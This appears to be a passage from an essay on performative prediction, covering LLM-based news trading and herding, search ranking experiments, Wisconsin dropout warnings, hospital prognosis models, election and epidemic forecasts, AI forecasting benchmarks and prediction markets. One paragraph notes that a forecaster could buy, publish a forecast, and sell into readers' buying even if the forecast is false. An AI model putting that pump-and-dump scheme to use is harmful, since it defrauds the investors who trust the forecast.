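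In the market's first reaction to overnight news, the shares GPT-4 favoured beat those it didn't on 93% of days. Nobody can trade on this reaction, since the price has moved by the time the market opens. But prices kept drifting in the same direction, by 0.34% on the first day and 0.19% on the second. The drift was strongest for small companies and bad news. Prices adjusted almost at once to earnings reports and clinical trial results, but more slowly to news that is harder to interpret, such as company insiders' trades in their own shares.

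The annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy based on this drift fell steadily:

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

If yearly returns follow a bell curve, a strategy with a ratio of 1.22 loses money in about one year in nine, while one with a ratio of 6.54 practically never does. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the decline suggestive evidence that traders had started to use language models. The timing fits only partly, because the largest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022. The late 2021 figure also rests on a single quarter.

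*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a second news strategy with a similar history. Didisheim and colleagues built it from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Its Sharpe ratio, measured over five years at a time, fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after suitable language models became widely available in 2018. Didisheim and colleagues attribute the fall to crowding, meaning that too many traders were following similar strategies, but again only the timing links the fall to crowding.

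News about the largest companies may offer no profitable trade once the market opens. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on news about companies in the S&P 500 index. The models' judgements had a correlation of about 0.075 with the overnight price change and no clear relationship with price changes after the market opened. The study also gives a reason to distrust more impressive results on old data, because models may have memorised how a company's shares moved after the news. When the researchers removed the companies' names from the news, the commercial models still identified between 62% and 74% of them.

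### Many traders with the same model

Traders who trade on the same pattern can also strengthen it for a while. If they buy shares that have recently risen, they push those shares up further. McLean and Pontiff mention an earlier finding that returns from this momentum strategy increased after a 1993 paper about it. Another of Yudkowsky's readers described how a bubble ends when everyone wants to sell just before everyone else does, so the first sellers can start the crash. Financial regulators worry that AI could make traders act more alike. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr warned in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and increase volatility, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) lists reports by the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund and two international bodies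 of regulators that identify similar risks.

Experiments on herding are fairly reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a preliminary Federal Reserve staff paper, put language models through classic experiments in which each participant receives a private hint about an investment and sees what earlier participants chose. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their own hint 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human professionals. Chains of participants copying one another occurred in at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the humans'. Hansen and Lee add that the models can be induced to herd when herding is the best strategy.

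But traders can act alike without copying one another, if they read the same news and reason about it in the same way. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trader's action into a part that corrects a wrong price and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average over N traders is

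(1 − r)σ²/N + rσ².

The first term vanishes as the number of traders grows, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues presented seven language models with 64 market situations. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging over any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010. More capable models acted more alike, even when they came from different companies. This pattern is not yet established and needs to be checked again, because the study covered only seven models.

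The researchers then simulated a market for one share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Traders run by a language model could see the true value, while the others bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value as the proportion of model-run traders increased. The researchers also gave every model-run trader the same false commentary, claiming that the value they saw was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were model-run, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

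A wrong price is usually corrected by traders who have better information and profit from the mistake, but the simulation had no traders who knew more than the models. In a real market, the models' shared mistake would give such traders an unusually good opportunity, and they could correct the price if there were enough of them with enough money. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical study that combines performative prediction with correlated trading, gives a reason to doubt that there would be. People who rely on AI for long enough lose the skill to judge prices themselves, and a market that has come to depend on similar models can't easily stop relying on them.

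### What stays predictable

Suppose a drug company's share will be worth $100 if a regulator approves its new drug and $20 if not, and everybody knows that approval has a 90% chance. The share costs 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = $92. The 90% forecast is correct and useful to patients and hospitals, but it doesn't help anybody beat the market. Sales, earnings and harvests can likewise be easy to predict even when the prices that depend on them are not. Forecasts affect these outcomes much less than they affect prices, because a trader who expects high sales can bid up the share but can't make customers buy the product.

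Some patterns in prices also survive publication because they are rewards for risk. Suppose a share will be worth either $150 or $50 next year with equal chances, and it will do badly in a recession, when many of its owners may also lose their jobs. Investors might pay only $95 for it, even though it will be worth $100 on average. A buyer can then expect a gain of about 5%. Publishing this fact doesn't remove the gain, because investors already knew about the risk and still don't want to bear it at a higher price. McLean and Pontiff quote the economist John Cochrane's argument that investors have no reason to change their portfolios when they read about such an opportunity.

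Other patterns last because they aren't worth exploiting. The drift GPT-4 predicted averaged 0.34% on the first day. An investor who pays more than that to open and close the positions loses money even when the model is right. Lopez-Lira and Tang think only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could profit from it.

### What a forecaster can earn

Suppose an AI system works out that a share trading at $100 is worth $110, and nobody else knows. Every 1,000 shares that the system's owner buys raise the price by a dollar. The owner can buy 10,000 shares before the price reaches $110, at an average of $105, and gains $50,000 when everyone else learns what the share is worth. Having ten times as much money wouldn't increase the gain. If ten firms run the same model at the same moment, they have to share the $50,000, and if running it costs each of them $10,000, only five can stay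 in business.

If the owner instead publishes the forecast before buying, and traders believe it, the price goes straight to $110 and the owner can no longer profit by trading. The forecast is still correct, so the owner could sell it to someone who needs the right price for another reason, such as a lender who accepts the shares as security. A forecaster paid for accuracy rather than trading profits also loses nothing by publishing.

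An owner who buys first and publishes afterwards can do better than either. Readers' buying pushes the price up, so the owner can sell without waiting for the news. This works just as well with a false forecast, as long as readers believe it until the owner has sold.

A system that discovers a pattern in old prices, such as a share that always rises on Fridays, is in a weaker position than one that knows a fact about a company. Keeping the pattern secret protects it only until another system finds it in the same data. The pattern may also be a fluke, and the risk grows with the number of patterns tested. A system that tries a million useless signals at the 5% level will find about 50,000 that seem to work, so its developers need much stricter tests than a researcher who tries a few dozen, and need to run them on prices the system has never seen.

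## How strongly deployed predictions influence outcomes

Arguments about self-consistent answers usually take the reaction function f as known. With real people, someone has to measure f, and hardly anyone has done so outside financial markets. The steepness of f matters because if f is shallow enough, there is only one self-consistent answer, and repeated correction will find it.

### Good forecasts and forecasts that made themselves true

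Suppose a newspaper has been printing a 10% chance of a run for many banks like the one with self-consistent answers at 10%, 60% and 90%, and about 10% of them have had runs. Judged against those outcomes, a forecast of 90% would have an average squared error of 0.73. But if the newspaper switches to printing 90% and depositors read it, 90% of the banks have runs and the error is 0.09, the same as when it printed 10%.

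Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the error of a new model in this way:

error after release = error on the old data + change in error caused by the release.

For the newspaper, this is 0.73 − 0.64 = 0.09. Developers can reduce the first term by learning more about the world as it is, and the second by steering the world towards outcomes that the model predicts well. Someone who has only the data from after the release can measure the total, but not how much of it comes from steering. The error would also be 0.09 if 90% of the banks would have failed anyway and the newspaper had noticed before publishing.

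Data from before the release help only if nothing else changed, since a recession could also have caused the extra runs. Separating the two explanations requires that some depositors not see a forecast, for reasons unrelated to their banks. The newspaper could withhold its forecasts for some banks, chosen at random, or a researcher could compare towns that got the paper with towns where a delivery strike kept it away. Either comparison estimates the effect of printing a forecast rather than none. Finding the shape of f, and therefore its fixed points, would require printing different numbers for similar banks, which would be hard to defend when people's savings are at stake.

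### Reordering search results

Changing the order of search results does much less harm. A search engine in effect predicts which result people will want and puts it first, which makes more people click on it. The size of that increase became a legal question in 2017, when the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect with a browser extension that could rearrange a page of search results before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly either left the page alone or made a change, such as swapping the first two results. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks during their ordinary searches, nearly all of them on Google.

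| Position of Google's top result | Share of clicks it received |
|---|---|
| First, as Google intended | 43% |
| Second | 24% |
| Third | about 16% |

Moving the top result down one place therefore reduced its clicks by 44%. On pages with a shopping box, the lower place combined with the advertisements and boxes reduced its clicks by 66%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate from these effects that Google could redirect about 30% of the traffic of a shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, most of them while the site is among the top two results.

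The influence is self-fulfilling. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, so an engineer who checked only whether the top result was the most popular would have approved every order. This is why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call the orders close to performatively stable. But Google's order also reflected what people wanted, because the result it ranked first got more clicks in first place than other results did when moved there. Both effects were visible only because the extension swapped results at random.

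The main doubt is that the volunteers, whom the researchers recruited personally or by email, may not search as other people do. The European Commission had reported a similar effect for British users when a result moved down two places, which is some reassurance. The experiment also measured the effect of a result's position rather than of a stated probability, so nobody can use it to find a fixed point.

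### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. These predictions were supposed to be self-defeating, because a school that learns a pupil is at high risk can help.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 pupils in an early warning system. The system sorted them well by risk: nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of the high-risk ones. These rates don't show whether the warnings helped, since nobody knows how the high-risk pupils would have done without them.

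To find out, the researchers used the cutoffs between the labels. Pupils whose estimated chance of graduating was just below about 75.5% got the high-risk label, and those just above it got the moderate label. Pupils so close to the cutoff should be similar except for the label. Among 1,888 of them, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the data are also compatible with no effect. An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. With about twice as many pupils near the cutoff, the same estimate would have ruled out zero.

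Even a precise estimate would not show how the label affects pupils. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes former pupils who thought that labelling children as high risk holds them back, which would make the prediction self-fulfilling. The 4.8 points would then be the benefit of the help minus this harm. Schools may also have moved their attention from pupils just above the cutoff to pupils just below it, which would create a difference between the two groups without increasing the number of graduates. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never prescribed what schools should do about the scores and didn't systematically record what they did, so it is hard to say whether pupils got too little help or help that didn't work.

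An earlier trial randomly chose about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt a warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence than the rest but did no better on the other measures, such as suspensions and low grades.

Wisconsin's scores were also consistently too pessimistic. In groups where 80% of pupils graduated, the typical score was around 35% for White pupils and closer to 60% for other pupils. Warnings that helped pupils graduate would produce errors in this direction, but so would a badly fitted model. A badly fitted model seems likelier to explain most of the gap, because errors of 45 and 20 points are far larger than the estimated effect of the label, although that estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff.

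If the label does add 4.8 points, a few pupils have no self-consistent score. Suppose a pupil has a 73% chance of graduating without the high-risk label. Any score below 75.5% brings the label and raises the chance to 77.8%, while any higher score leaves it at 73%. But a score of 75.4% is wrong by only 2.4 points. This problem affects only pupils whose chance without the label is between about 70.7% and 75.5%. The Covid example has the same kind of jump, but here it hardly matters because the best available score is never off by much more than 2.4 points.

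### Prognoses that harm patients

Doctors sometimes withhold a burdensome treatment from patients who seem unlikely to live long enough to benefit. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

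Suppose there are equally many patients of each kind, and radiotherapy makes no difference to those with slow-growing tumours. Discrimination, the usual measure of such a model, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours, alive at six months | 70% | 70% |
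| Fast-growing tumours, alive at six months | 50% | 30% |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The hospital would see that the model had become better at telling patients apart, and the reason would be that 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours had died within six months.

A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model gave these patients a 50% chance of survival and only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect. A model that stays calibrated is therefore useless for deciding whom to treat, while one that loses its calibration may have helped or harmed patients. If the hospital retrains the model on its new patients, the check no longer detects the change. The model then gives patients with fast-growing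 tumours a 30% chance, which is self-consistent, and the new data include no treated patients from whom the hospital could learn that the chance might be 50% with treatment.

These results come from proofs and simulations rather than patient records, so they show that such harm is possible but not how common it is. The proofs assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. Under these assumptions, if a hospital that treated nobody begins to treat patients at high risk of a heart attack, a fall in discrimination means that the treatment is working. A manager would then be wrong to withdraw the model for poor performance.

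*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) draws the same contrast between two kinds of hospital model. A warning that a patient will soon be readmitted can lead to follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. These are also illustrations, and the paper doesn't estimate how often either happens.

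Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a randomized trial that gives the model to some caregivers and not others, then compares their patients' outcomes. This directly measures whether patients are better off, so there is no need to estimate f. Regulators in the United States and Europe have so far focused on monitoring a model's predictive performance, which would not have revealed the harm in the radiotherapy example.

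### Election forecasts and turnout

A voter who reads that one candidate is almost certain to win may decide that voting isn't worth the trouble. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which such forecasts made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. In one experiment, described on a web page of the same name, a national sample read about an invented race. Those who saw a candidate's probability of winning were much more certain about who would win than those who saw the equivalent vote share with its margin of error.

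Many readers may not realise that a small lead in votes can mean a high probability of winning. If a candidate is expected to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, and such estimates are typically off by about two points, her chance of winning is 84%. Someone who takes that figure to mean a lopsided race greatly overestimates her lead in votes.

The evidence on turnout comes from an economic game in which very high and very low probabilities reduced voting, according to Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters*. People may not treat a real election like the game, since many vote out of habit or duty. After the 2016 American election, Hillary Clinton said that people had apologised to her for not voting because they thought she didn't need them. But *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”* concedes that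 the research can't determine whether forecasts decided that election.

A forecast that lowers turnout can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, depending on which candidate loses more voters. Suppose the forecast of 84% keeps 1% of the leading candidate's supporters at home and has no effect on her opponent's. Her expected share falls from 52% to about 51.7%, and her chance of winning from 84% to about 81%. If the opponent's supporters stay home instead, the leader's chance rises by a similar amount. If both sides lose the same proportion of voters, the forecast changes the turnout but not the result. To work out the self-consistent forecast, a pollster would need to know the size of the effect on each side.

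### Epidemics

Epidemic forecasts have been much further off than any of these, apparently because people acted on them. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would report about 550,000 cases of Ebola by late January if nobody did more to stop it. Governments and aid organisations did much more, and the entire West African epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything about it. The government ordered a lockdown a week later.

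Both forecasts described what would happen without any response, so the lower numbers neither refute nor confirm them. The same numbers could have followed a forecast that was ten times too high and measures that achieved little. The direction of the effect seems clear, but measuring its size requires two estimates. The first is how much the measures reduced the epidemic, which researchers can attempt by comparing places that acted at different times. The second is how much the forecast contributed to the measures, and for this there is no comparable case in which British ministers hadn't read it. The ministers had also seen the news from Italian hospitals, and many people had begun to stay at home before the government told them to.

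### How good are AI forecasters?

An AI system can influence events through its forecasts only if people have a reason to rely on them. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, tests language models on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have learned the answers in training. In October 2025, the best model had an average squared error of 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. By extending the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

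Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus had similar results. Professional forecasters still beat the AI entrants in the first half of 2025, but that summer a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in an open contest. These results are about a year old, and language models have improved a lot since then. The best systems may already match the best human forecasters, though extrapolating from past improvement is weak evidence that they do.

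A good score in such a contest is weak evidence of how well a system would cope with a strong reaction to its own answers. Few people read a contest entry before the event and fewer act on it, so the reaction function is nearly flat and a system can do well without modelling its influence. It might do worse if depositors began to read its predictions about their bank.

No published study seems to have measured whether an AI system's forecast changed the event it was about. For events that happen to many people separately, such as loan defaults or hospital readmissions, a company could already measure this by withholding a random share of its forecasts. For a single election or war, it could at most show different forecasts to different readers, compare what they do, and then guess how their choices combine to affect the outcome.

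### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so the price is a public forecast. The price could influence the event by changing how people who see it act. Traders may also try to bring about the outcome they bet on, and they would have reason to do so even if nobody else saw the price.

In at least one clear case, a market influenced the event it was predicting. In October 2025, people were betting on which words speakers would use on an earnings call of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market and read out several of the words. This was easy for him to do, whereas changing the course of a bank run or an election is usually harder. The case also doesn't show the slope, meaning how much the outcome changes when the prediction changes.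 Armstrong was apparently responding to the list of words rather than to their prices, and might have done the same if every contract had cost ten cents more.

As with AI forecasts, nobody seems to have measured how much a change in a market's price alters the probability of the event. Markets and published forecasts can also influence each other. *Projecting confidence* mentions a 2012 suggestion by the political scientist Josh Tucker that forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight might be driving prediction markets. If so, agreement between the market and the website gave readers less independent evidence than it seemed to. A researcher who found that events tend to follow market prices would also have to work out whether people were reacting to the market, the website, or the news that both were using.
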